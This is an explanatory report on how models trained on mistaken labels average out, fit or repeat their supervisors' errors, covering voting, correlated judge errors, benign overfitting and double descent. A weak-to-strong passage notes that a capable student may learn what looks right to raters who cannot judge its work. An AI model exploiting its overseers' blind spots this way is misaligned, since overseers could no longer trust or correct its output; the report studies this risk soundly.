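# Do Larger Models Average Out Their Supervisors' Mistakes or Memorize Them?

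## The question and the terms it needs

Supervised learning means training a model on examples that come with answers. The supervisor is whatever supplies the answers, which may be a person, a group of raters, a program or another model. The model being trained is the student. When the supervisor makes mistakes, the student can average them out, memorize them without harm, or repeat them on inputs that nobody has labelled. The outcome depends a great deal on the kind of mistake, and it can change as models and datasets grow.

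Suppose a company wants a model to sort customer messages into complaints, neutral messages and praise, and hires raters to label a large batch. Occasionally a rater loses focus and clicks the wrong button. The raters also all miss sarcasm, so any of them would label "Great, third broken kettle this month, love it" as praise.

The raters in the example have an exaggerated blind spot. They catch no sarcasm, which keeps the arithmetic simple, whereas real raters catch some but still have difficulty. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for sarcastic and non-sarcastic tweets they had written, then collected three labels per tweet from other people and kept the most common one. Measured against what the writers meant, those labels reached an F-score of 0.616, where 1 means no missed sarcasm and no false alarms.

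### Labels as truth plus error

We can code a complaint as −1, a neutral message as 0 and praise as +1. Each label then equals the true value plus an error. The kettle message has a true value of −1 and a label of +1, so its error is +2. If a slip labels praise as neutral, the error is −1.

Psychometrics and survey research have long used this equation, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry it over to labelling for machine learning. They split the error into three parts:

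error = (difficulty of the item) + (tendency of the rater) + (slip of the moment)

Sarcasm is a property of the item, and in the example every rater who reads the kettle message gets the same +2. Marking anything short as neutral is a stable tendency of an individual rater. The misplaced click is a one-time slip, and the same rater might label the same message correctly later.

In this report, a random error is a wrong label that nobody could predict from the input. A systematic error depends on features of the input, so similar inputs get the same wrong label. Supervisors that are language models also make both kinds of error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) classifies variation from sampling a model's output as random error, and a model's consistent misclassification of certain topics as systematic error.

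*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) models each supervisor as the true function plus an error function, without requiring the errors to have mean zero or be independent of one another. In this notation, adding some function *h* to the truth and subtracting the same *h* from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged. The company's spreadsheet therefore looks the same whether the kettle message is a complaint that everyone misread or praise that everyone read correctly. Disagreement among raters reveals only the errors they do not share. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from practical work on faulty data mined from scientific papers: once a systematic error has become the majority, no purely statistical detector can tell it from the truth. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the labels, such as a customer's own account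 of what the message meant.

The literature on noisy labels classifies label noise more finely. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) sets out this classification in one notation. Let *y* be the true class, *ỹ* the label, *x* the message and *K* the number of classes.

Uniform (or symmetric) noise flips a label with a fixed probability *δ* and spreads the flips evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong classes, so each wrong class has probability *δ*/(*K* − 1). With three classes and *δ* = 6%, a complaint is labeled "neutral" 3% of the time and "praise" 3% of the time.

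Under class-dependent noise, the probability of each recorded label depends only on the message's true class: P(*ỹ* = *j* | *x*, *y* = *i*) = *T*<sub>ij</sub>, where *T* is a table with one row per true class. Suppose the "complaint" button sits next to "neutral" and far from "praise". Complaints might then be labeled "neutral" 5% of the time and "praise" 1% of the time. This makes it partly predictable which wrong label a complaint will get, but the complaint's wording doesn't affect whether it is mislabeled.

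Input-dependent (or instance-dependent) noise drops that restriction, so the probability P(*ỹ* | *x*, *y*) can depend on the message itself. Sarcasm is of this type. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the milder example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. Doctors may misread a blurry X-ray more often and still err in either direction, whereas the raters' errors on sarcasm are always towards praise. Only an error with a consistent direction is systematic in the sense used here.

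That same work assumes, for a problem with two classes, that at every input the chance of flipping a true negative and the chance of flipping a true positive add up to less than one. The label then carries some information about the truth. Without the neutral class, messages that sound like the kettle one fail this condition. Raters mark them as praise whether the writer was sincere or furious, so the chance of flipping a true positive is zero and the chance of flipping a true negative is one. The sum is exactly one, so the label carries no information about the truth for these messages.

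The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that most algorithms of the time dealt with noise that doesn't depend on the input, because input-dependent noise is harder to model. A reassuring result about "label noise" may therefore apply to labelers' misplaced clicks but not to their misreadings of sarcasm.

### Two meanings of "memorize"

Training error is the share of training examples on which the student's answer differs from the label it received. Unless stated otherwise, test error is the share of new examples on which the student's answer differs from the true answer. If the company used the same raters to label its test set, a student that copied their mistake of reading sarcasm as praise would be marked correct.

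A student with zero training error interpolates, meaning that it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. People often call this memorizing the supervisor's mistakes, but they also use "memorizing" for a student that makes those mistakes on new inputs. In this report, a student *fits* an error when it reproduces a wrong label on the training example that had it, and *repeats* the error when it makes the same kind of mistake on new inputs.

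A model can fit errors in its training data without repeating them on new inputs. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, after replacing 5% of the answers with random ones. For example, one training line read 3012 + 2473 = 7143, where the true sum is 5485. Every digit of a false answer differed from the true digit, so correct addition could not produce any part of it. By the end of training, the models gave the false answers to the corrupted sums almost perfectly, and they were also almost perfect on new sums. The scoring used the first digit of the answer. Statisticians use the term "benign overfitting" when the extra error caused by fitting wrong labels exactly shrinks to zero as the data grow.

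A student can also repeat errors without fitting them. Take a very simple student that classifies messages by adding up a score for each word. Suppose every sarcastic message in the training set contains "refund" or "cancel", words that mostly occur in plain complaints. Their negative scores outweigh the positive score for "great", so the student calls all of these messages complaints and fits none of the raters' sarcasm errors. Then a new customer writes "Great, thanks a lot, another evening without internet." No word in this message has a negative score, so the student answers "praise", repeating the raters' error.

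Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a formal measure that sharpens the distinction. Train the student many times on the full dataset, and many times with one example left out. The memorization score of that example is

P(student gives the example's label, trained with it) − P(student gives the example's label, trained without it)

Feldman treats a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. For example, a plain complaint might be labeled "praise" because of a misplaced click. An interpolating student predicts "praise" nearly every time if the message is in its training set and hardly ever if it isn't, so the score is close to 1. The kettle message is also labeled "praise", but so are thousands of other sarcastic messages. A student trained without the kettle message would probably still predict "praise" for it, so the score is close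 to 0.

By this measure, the student has memorized the harmless slip but not the blind spot, which it has learned as a rule, the way it learns everything else. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) states the converse, that if the rest of the data cannot predict a label, a model can fit it only by memorizing it. A high score does not prove that a label is mistaken, because a correctly labelled message in a rare dialect can score just as high. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that existing frameworks too often lump rare but valid examples together with noise.

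### What "larger" can mean

"Larger models" covers several changes that need not have the same effect.

A model can be larger by having more parameters, the numbers it learns during training. Researchers call a model overparameterized when it has many more parameters than training examples, which usually lets it fit every training label.

The student can have more pretraining. Before the company's student is trained on any labels, it has normally learned to predict large amounts of ordinary text, including plenty of sarcasm. Pretraining may therefore give it a notion of sarcasm that the raters lack. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) ranks its models by the amount of computation used in pretraining, which spans seven orders of magnitude.

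A training run can have more labels, either from more messages with one label each or from more raters for each message. It can also make more passes over the same labels, which adds no information but gives the student more chances to fit individual examples.

Experiments often change several of these at once. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, for instance, Wen, Qiu and colleagues pair Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as supervisor with Qwen3-4B-Base as student. The student has about eight times as many parameters, but it also comes from a later model generation. If the student handles its supervisor's errors well, the parameter count may have little to do with it.

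### Bias, variance and the choice among solutions

Suppose the company repeats the whole exercise many times, each time with fresh messages and fresh labels from the same pool of raters, and looks at what the resulting students make of one new message. Bias is the gap between their average answer and the truth. Variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. For squared error the two add up exactly:

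expected error = bias² + variance

Random slips differ from one repetition to the next, so an evenly balanced slip contributes scatter. The sarcasm error comes back every time and shifts the average. (Slips that favour one direction can shift it too.)

In the classical view, a model with too few parameters underfits, meaning it cannot capture the pattern even in its training data. A model with too many parameters overfits, meaning it fits random quirks of the training sample. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the conventional view that test error falls and then rises as parameters increase, while training error keeps falling.

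A large enough student can reproduce the training labels in many ways, and these solutions can label new messages completely differently. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) argues that parameter count and training error alone do not explain why some solutions generalize and others merely memorize. The outcome also depends on which solution training produces.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. His example is a high-order polynomial fitted to data that lie on a straight line. The polynomial can pass through every point in countless ways, most of which swing widely between the points. A penalty that rises with the order of each term favors the straight line without ruling out the other curves. When this kind of preference comes from the training procedure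 itself instead of a written penalty, it is called implicit regularization.

### Students stronger than their supervisors

Nothing so far requires the student to be less capable than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues designed an experiment for the opposite case. They train a small pretrained model on true labels and let it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes and all. A much stronger pretrained model then trains on those labels. For comparison, they train the same strong model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. If the student beats the small model that taught it, they speak of weak-to-strong generalization, and they measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

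PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student matched its supervisor, 1 means it did as well as it would have with the true labels, and a negative value means it did worse than its supervisor.

PGR depends on how many errors a student makes, regardless of their kind. Suppose the company's raters mislabel 5% of messages through slips and another 5% by misreading sarcasm, so their accuracy is 90%, and a student trained on true labels would reach 100%. A student that avoids every slip but repeats every sarcasm error scores 95%, for a PGR of 0.5. A student that somehow did the reverse would have the same PGR. Telling these two students apart requires looking at the messages they got wrong.

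As Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains, the weak model in these experiments stands in for people, and the strong one for systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Developers steer today's language models largely through human ratings of their output, which works when the raters can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no rater could reliably judge. If the raters' errors on such work are random, a capable student may well learn the correct answers despite them. If the errors are systematic, the student may learn what looks right to the raters, and nobody will have the true labels needed to tell the difference, whereas the company in the kettle example can check by phoning the customer. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that the AI pioneers Geoffrey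 Hinton and Paul Christiano both warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and about the shrinking time left to make such systems safe.

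## How repeated labels cancel random errors

Suppose the company sends one message to many raters and keeps the most common label. If the raters' errors are random, that label can be correct even when most of the individual labels are wrong, because the correct label only has to be more common than each incorrect one.

### When the correct label stays the most common

With *K* classes and uniform noise that flips a share *p* of the labels, the correct label is the most common one when

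1 − *p* > *p*/(*K* − 1), which rearranges to *p* < (*K* − 1)/*K*

The limit is 50% for two classes, 67% for the company's three and 90% for ten. With ten classes and *p* = 85%, the correct class still gets the most labels, because it has 15% of them and each wrong class has 9.4%.

This tolerance exists because the errors are scattered across classes. If they all fall in the same wrong class, the correct label is the most common only while *p* is below 50%, however many classes there are. For the kettle message, *p* is 100% and every label is "praise", so the correct label never appears.

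### Voting, and raters who err together

The condition describes what happens with an unlimited supply of labels. With a handful, a wrong label can win by chance. Take a yes/no question, such as whether a message is a complaint, and an odd number *n* of raters who each answer wrongly with probability *p*, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when more than half of them are:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*<sup>*j*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup>, summed over *j* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

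where C(*n*, *j*) counts the ways to choose which *j* raters err. If each rater is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 21.6% of the time, a majority of 11 about 7.8%, and a majority of 21 about 2.6%. But if the same 30% of messages fool every rater, a majority of 11 is wrong on 30% of messages, exactly as often as one rater alone.

Most groups of raters fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose each label's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the sum of *n* errors is *n*σ² from the individual errors plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives

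variance of the mean = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

With ρ = 0 this is σ²/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as raters are added. With any positive ρ it levels off at ρσ². The same formula shows how many independent labels would be as informative as the *n* correlated ones:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand raters are worth fewer than ten independent ones.

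Developers now often use panels of language models as judges, in the hope that models from different companies make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, nine votes are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and any number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

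The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where judges with the same individual error patterns voted independently. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Other ways of counting the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap. Human annotators often disagreed on these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. However, Kohli also found about two effective votes on RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two responses.

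More capable judges don't seem to avoid shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Five smaller, freely downloadable models were right only 66% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.20. Hossain and colleagues do not identify the cause. Wrong answers in the benchmark itself could contribute, because every accurate judge would be marked wrong on those items.

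The errors of strong and weak judges had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding the five weak models to six strong ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while the three strongest models alone were right on 93.3%. The effective number of votes measures how independent the errors are, so adding less accurate judges can raise it.

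### Pooling labels across similar inputs

The company can rarely afford 11 labels for each message and usually buys one. The student can still average out random errors because it learns from many similar messages.

Suppose the student assigns the same probabilities to every message in a group, with *r*<sub>k</sub> for class *k*, and a share *q*<sub>k</sub> of the group's labels belongs to that class. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, is −log of the probability the student gave to the recorded label. Its average over the group is −Σ *q*<sub>k</sub> log *r*<sub>k</sub>, which is smallest when *r*<sub>k</sub> = *q*<sub>k</sub> for every class. The student's most probable answer is then the group's most common label.

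Training approaches this point in small steps. Each label raises the score of the recorded class and lowers the others, and the average push on class *k* is proportional to *q*<sub>k</sub> − *r*<sub>k</sub>. Suppose ten classes all start at a probability of 0.1. With perfect labels, the average push is +0.9 on the correct class and −0.1 on each wrong one. If 80% of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other nine classes, the pushes become +0.1 and −0.011. The student still moves in the right direction, but the average push is only a ninth as strong.

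Noisier labels require more data. With two classes coded as −1 and +1, an error rate of *p* shrinks the average label to (1 − 2*p*) times the true value, while the mean of *n* labels still scatters by roughly 1/√*n*. To keep the same ratio of signal to scatter, *n* has to grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2*p*)². That is 2.8 times as many labels at a 20% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%, while at 50% no number of labels is enough. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) uses the same rule, treating *D* noisy labels as equivalent to *D*(1 − 2*p*)² clean ones, and relates it to learning theory from 1988.

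*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) extends the reasoning to error rates that vary from input to input. Its measure, relative signal strength, compares the lead of the most common label with the lead it would have without errors. Suppose a message is certainly neutral, and raters label it "neutral" 60% of the time, "complaint" 30% and "praise" 10%. The lead shrinks from 100 points to 30, so the signal strength is 0.3. With two classes and no doubt about the truth, the signal strength equals 1 − 2*p* as long as the error rate *p* is below 50%. It is zero when the most common label is wrong.

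For a student that ignores the noise and picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, they prove that the extra error on new inputs is at most about

ε + (1/κ)√(*V*/*n*)

Here κ is a chosen level of signal strength, ε is the share of inputs that do not exceed it, *V* measures how flexible the set of available classifiers is, and *n* is the number of labels. The second term follows the earlier rule: if κ is halved, *n* must quadruple to compensate. More labels do not reduce the first term, which includes messages like the kettle one. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method restricted to the noisy labels can do much better in the worst case. Their guarantee is only useful when *V* is small compared with *n*, so it is uninformative for networks flexible enough to fit every training label.

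The student can pool labels only across inputs it treats as similar. "Where is my parcel?" and "Still no delivery after two weeks" share no words, so a student that only counts words can't use a label on one to help classify the other. A pretrained model may represent both as complaints about late deliveries and pool their labels. Zhu and colleagues got the best results to date on CIFAR-N, a set of small photographs with real human labelling errors, by fitting a simple linear classifier to features that another network had learned without labels.

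Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied a problem close to the company's. They trained two models to sort messages by topic, department or urgency, using the same 2,818 examples written by a language model. One was a pretrained language model with about 395 million parameters, and the other was a classifier based on word and character counts. With clean labels, the two were almost equally accurate, at 86.9% and 85.9%. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered the pretrained model's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and the counting classifier's by 6.9. At 40%, the losses were 8.7 and 19.5 points. Errors concentrated on one easily confused wrong label did more damage than scattered ones. Wider pooling would explain the pretrained model's smaller losses, but the two models also train differently, and the pretrained model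 had only one run at each noise level.

Khan and Misri also estimated how large a clean set would perform as well as the noisy one. With 20% random errors, the full set did as well as a clean set 39% of its size, and half the set did as well as a clean set 34% of its size. The two-class formula gives 36%. The match is probably a little lucky, because most of the questions had three or more possible answers, and scattered errors should weaken the signal less for those questions than for questions with two.

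### Massive label noise

The best-known demonstration of this kind of averaging in neural networks comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). Rolnick, Veit and colleagues took a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added α randomly labelled images for each one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they raised α as high as 100. At that level, about 11 of every 101 labels for a digit are correct and about 10 name each of the wrong digits, so 89% of the labels are wrong, just under the 90% limit for ten classes. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, still recognized 91% of new digits.

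Networks tolerated fewer random labels on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, which has photographs in ten categories, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the correct category was among the network's top five guesses about 70% of the time with five random labels per correct one.

They also tested errors that favoured particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread errors until the favoured wrong digit was almost as common as the correct one. This matches the prediction that a model can learn the correct label as long as it is the most common one.

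These results may look stronger than they are because the same image usually appeared many times with different labels. The network could nearly count votes on each image, and it could not have memorized contradictory labels. Rolnick and colleagues therefore repeated one MNIST experiment with the noisy labels on separate images and got essentially identical results, so the network was pooling labels across different images of the same digit. Random labels on pictures from a related collection did about half as much harm as random labels on the task's own images, and random labels on pure static did none. This makes sense if a label mainly affects inputs that resemble the image it is attached to.

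The condition alone does not explain all of the results. If it did, accuracy would stay flat as noise rose and collapse only once a wrong label became the most common. Accuracy fell well before that point. The simplest network on MNIST dropped to 40% at α = 100, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also declined, although the correct label was still the most common everywhere. The number of correct labels stayed fixed, so a shortage of them can't be the reason.

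Random variation in a finite set of labels is a better explanation. Adding α random labels per correct one weakens the signal by a factor of 1 + α. By the earlier argument, the total number of labels must then grow in proportion to (1 + α)², and the number of correct ones in proportion to 1 + α. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, a fivefold increase compared with a predicted 4.6-fold increase. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated training steps that average over unlimited noisy labels, accuracy no longer fell as α rose.

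Larger networks generally lost less accuracy to the noise than smaller ones. They also had different architectures, so the experiments do not show that parameter count was responsible.

Researchers have since used the cancellation argument to justify training on labels from other models. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) cites it for a student model that learns from a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The paper cautions that a network may eventually overfit if the wrong labels are consistently related to features of the input.

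### Most probable answers and sampled answers

A student that has learned the vote shares can either give its most probable answer or sample, which means drawing an answer at random according to its probabilities, as chatbots commonly do. If slips mislabel 20% of some kind of message and the student has learned this share exactly, its most probable answer is always right, but its sampled answers are wrong 20% of the time.

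The noise therefore remains in the probabilities even when it has disappeared from the top answers. In Khan and Misri's experiment with 40% random errors, the pretrained model was right on 78% of the test messages but gave its top answer an average probability of only about 54%. Part of that gap may come from a later step that adjusted the model's confidence using some of the same noisy labels.

A setting called temperature (τ) moves a model between the two ways of answering. In the usual version, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% stay the same. At τ = 0.5, they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at τ = 0.1, the top answer gets 99.9%.

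In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask when a model that only imitates experts can outperform all of them. They prove that it can't at a sampling temperature of 1 if each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example. A perfect imitator then answers like an expert picked at random, so its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. At a low temperature, the model gives the experts' most popular answer. If that answer scores higher on average than the best expert, the model does too at every sufficiently low temperature.

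They tested this by training language models with 50 million parameters on records of chess games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder, each in their own way, so the most popular move avoids the blunder. After about 15 moves, nearly every game reaches a position that appears in no other game in the data, so here too the model must be pooling across similar positions.

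The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the better players' games were less diverse, leaving fewer individual errors to cancel. In common positions, the players' choice of moves did vary less as the rating limit rose. However, their measure also counts variation between good moves as diversity, and the explanation is based on only three models.

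Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, in a setting where they controlled the errors. They invented a world of fictional people and places, along with simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, over 80% of the model's most probable answers were correct. When the model sampled its answers at temperature τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

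An expert who was wrong about a fact repeated the same false belief every time it came up. The errors could still cancel because different experts held different false beliefs, so about 20 of them agreed on the true answer while the other 80 gave differing answers. A rater's consistent errors can therefore average out as well as random slips do, provided other raters don't share them. Abreu and colleagues note that in reality non-experts often have the same misconceptions.

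Choosing the most probable answer helps only while the student is still pooling labels across examples. A student that fits each training label separately gives nearly all its probability to the recorded label, right or wrong, so lowering the temperature changes nothing on those examples. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), small networks early in training gave the true label as their top answer for 83–96% of the mislabelled examples, but by the end of training they had memorized almost all of the wrong labels.

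## Fitting every wrong label without harm to predictions

A student that trains for long enough can fit nearly every wrong label, but how much this harms its predictions on new inputs varies widely. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) trained five kinds of student on the same noisy data. Each input was a number from 0 to 7 plus 16 irrelevant yes/no features, and the correct label was whether the number was at least 4. Nikolaou flipped 20% of the labels for even numbers and 10% for odd ones. With 4,096 examples, all five students fitted nearly every label, including the flipped ones. On new, equally noisy examples, a single decision tree had an error rate 13.1 percentage points above the best possible. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, was only 0.5 points above it.

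The fifth student, which Nikolaou built for the purpose, did best, with an excess of 0.1 points. It keeps its training labels in a look-up table and returns the stored label whenever it sees a training input. For any other input, it takes a vote among the training examples with the same number. The wrong labels are all in the table, but they almost never affect predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou proves that every interpolating student stores the same amount of label noise, about 2,400 bits in this task. The students differ in how much that noise affects their predictions on new inputs.

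An ordinary model has no separate table for its training labels. Linear regression shows how training can produce a similar result using only weights.

### The smallest exact fit

In linear regression, the student multiplies each of an input's *d* features by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting *n* labels exactly means solving *n* equations for *d* weights. When there are more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights usually solve all the equations, however wrong some of the labels are.

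Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. With squared error, every step adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they therefore always remain a combination of training inputs, and only one exact fit has that form. Any other exact fit equals this one plus an extra set of weights that contributes nothing on any training input. Geometrically, the extra piece is perpendicular to all the training inputs, so adding it can only make the weights longer. Gradient descent therefore ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix *X* and the labels in a vector *y*, this solution is

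*θ̂* = *X*<sup>T</sup>(*XX*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>*y*

This is a simple case of implicit regularization, since training kept the student's weights small without an explicit penalty on large ones. Other training methods can lead to other solutions. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for some other norms, whether the smallest exact fit harms predictions can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

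To see why a small norm helps, suppose each customer message has 10,000 weak features, each +1 or −1 at random and unrelated to whether the message is a complaint. One complaint is mislabeled +1 instead of −1, so the student has to raise its answer on that message by 2 to fit the label. The smallest change that does this moves the weight of every weak feature by 0.0002, upwards where the message has +1 and downwards where it has −1. On this message, all 10,000 contributions are positive and add up to 2. On a new message, about half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel and typically change the student's answer by only about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02.

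When many labels are wrong, their leftovers on a new message add up like independent random amounts. If *n* labels have errors of variance σ² and there are *m* weak features, with *m* much larger than *n*, the sum of the leftovers has a variance of about *n*σ²/*m*. Ten times as many weak features would therefore cut the harm to about a tenth.

If the true pattern also ended up in the weak features, it too would cancel out on new messages. Strong features, whose values vary more from message to message, protect against this. A small weight on a strong feature changes the answers a lot, so the exact fit with the smallest weights relies on strong features wherever they can explain the labels.

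### What the noise costs

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this balance succeeds. They describe the inputs by uncorrelated directions, each a fixed mixture of the original features, and sort them by variance, *λ*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *λ*<sub>2</sub> ≥ … . Two "effective ranks" then measure how many directions remain, in a practical sense, after setting aside the strongest *k*:

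*r*<sub>k</sub> = (Σ<sub>i>k</sub> *λ*<sub>i</sub>) / *λ*<sub>k+1</sub>

*R*<sub>k</sub> = (Σ<sub>i>k</sub> *λ*<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ<sub>i>k</sub> *λ*<sub>i</sub>²

If all the remaining directions have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If a few of them hold most of the remaining variance, both ranks are much smaller.

Now let *k* be the smallest number of directions to set aside so that *r*<sub>k</sub> is at least *bn*, where *b* is a constant greater than 1. If this *k* is small enough compared with *n*, the noise adds an expected squared error on new inputs of the order of

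σ²(*k*/*n* + *n*/*R*<sub>k</sub>)

The first term is the usual error from estimating *k* weights from *n* noisy labels. The second is the *n*σ²/*m* from the previous example, with *R*<sub>k</sub> as the number of weak directions. Bartlett and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form, so the error from noise is that large, up to constant factors. If no suitable *k* exists, the noise adds at least a fixed fraction of σ² to the error. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) similarly explains that when the effective rank is large, the small variances are roughly equal, which lets the error from overfitting spread evenly over many directions.

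The fitted model preserves the signal only if *r*<sub>0</sub>, the total variance divided by the largest single variance, is small compared with *n*. Overfitting is benign when *r*<sub>0</sub>/*n*, *k*/*n* and *n*/*R*<sub>k</sub> all shrink to zero as the data grow. These conditions are in tension because the weak directions must be numerous yet have little total variance. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) extends the analysis to two-class classification, and its results suggest that harmless fitting needs the same structure there.

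### A larger student with less harm

Suppose two students each train on 1,000 labels. Both have 10 strong directions, each with a variance of 1. The smaller student also has 2,000 weak directions and the larger one has 100,000, each with a variance of 0.0001. Both students can fit every label exactly.

Setting aside the 10 strong directions makes the first term *k*/*n* = 0.01 for both students. The second term is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 for the smaller student and 1,000/100,000 = 0.01 for the larger one. The noise therefore adds about 0.51σ² to the smaller student's error and 0.02σ² to the larger student's. These figures omit constant factors, which matter more for the smaller student. For Gaussian inputs, the second term is more exactly *n*/(*m* − *n* − 1), which raises the smaller student's total to about σ² and leaves the larger student's at about 0.02σ².

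A larger student can fit its supervisor's wrong labels without harming its predictions on new data, because it has more parameters with which to fit the errors. It doesn't average out the errors on the training set, and neither does a smaller student trained on the same labels.

The student keeps most of the signal here because the weak directions have so little variance. Together they act like the explicit penalty that ridge regression puts on large weights. The penalty equals their total variance, *m* × 0.0001, and it shrinks the weight on a strong direction to roughly *n*/(*n* + penalty) of its true value. For the larger student that is 1,000/1,010, or 99%. If each weak direction had a variance of 0.01 instead, half the signal would disappear. If all 100,010 directions were equally strong, only about 1% of it would remain. The noise would still add almost no error to the predictions, but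 the student would give nearly the same answer to every message.

The number of parameters also doesn't reliably indicate the number of useful weak directions. If 1,000 of the larger student's 100,000 weak directions had 100 times the variance of the others, *R*<sub>k</sub> would fall to about 3,900, and the second term would rise from 0.01 to about 0.26.

More labels do not necessarily help a student that fits all of them. With 10,000 labels, the larger student's first term falls to 0.001 but its second rises to 0.1, so label noise adds about five times as much error as it did with 1,000. The number of weak directions has to grow faster than the number of labels for this added error to vanish. Bartlett and colleagues also consider inputs with infinitely many directions and fixed variances. If the variance of the *k*th direction falls as a power of *k*, possibly with a logarithmic factor,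 overfitting is benign only when the variance shrinks like 1/*k* with a logarithmic factor that keeps the sum of the variances finite. They conclude that benign overfitting is unusual in infinite dimensions and much more common when the dimension is finite but far larger than the number of training examples.

### Double descent

A student that is only just large enough to fit its labels usually predicts worse than one that is too small to fit them or one that is much larger.

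This example again has *n* = 1,000 labels, but all *d* features are equally strong, and *γ* is *d*/*n*. Below 1,000 features, the student cannot fit every label, and the noise adds σ²*γ*/(1 − *γ*) to its prediction error, a formula given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Above 1,000 features, the noise adds σ²/(*γ* − 1) to the prediction error of the smallest exact fit.

| Features | Noise cost, in units of σ² |
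|---|---|
| 500 | 1 |
| 900 | 9 |
| 990 | 99 |
| 1,010 | 100 |
| 1,100 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 |

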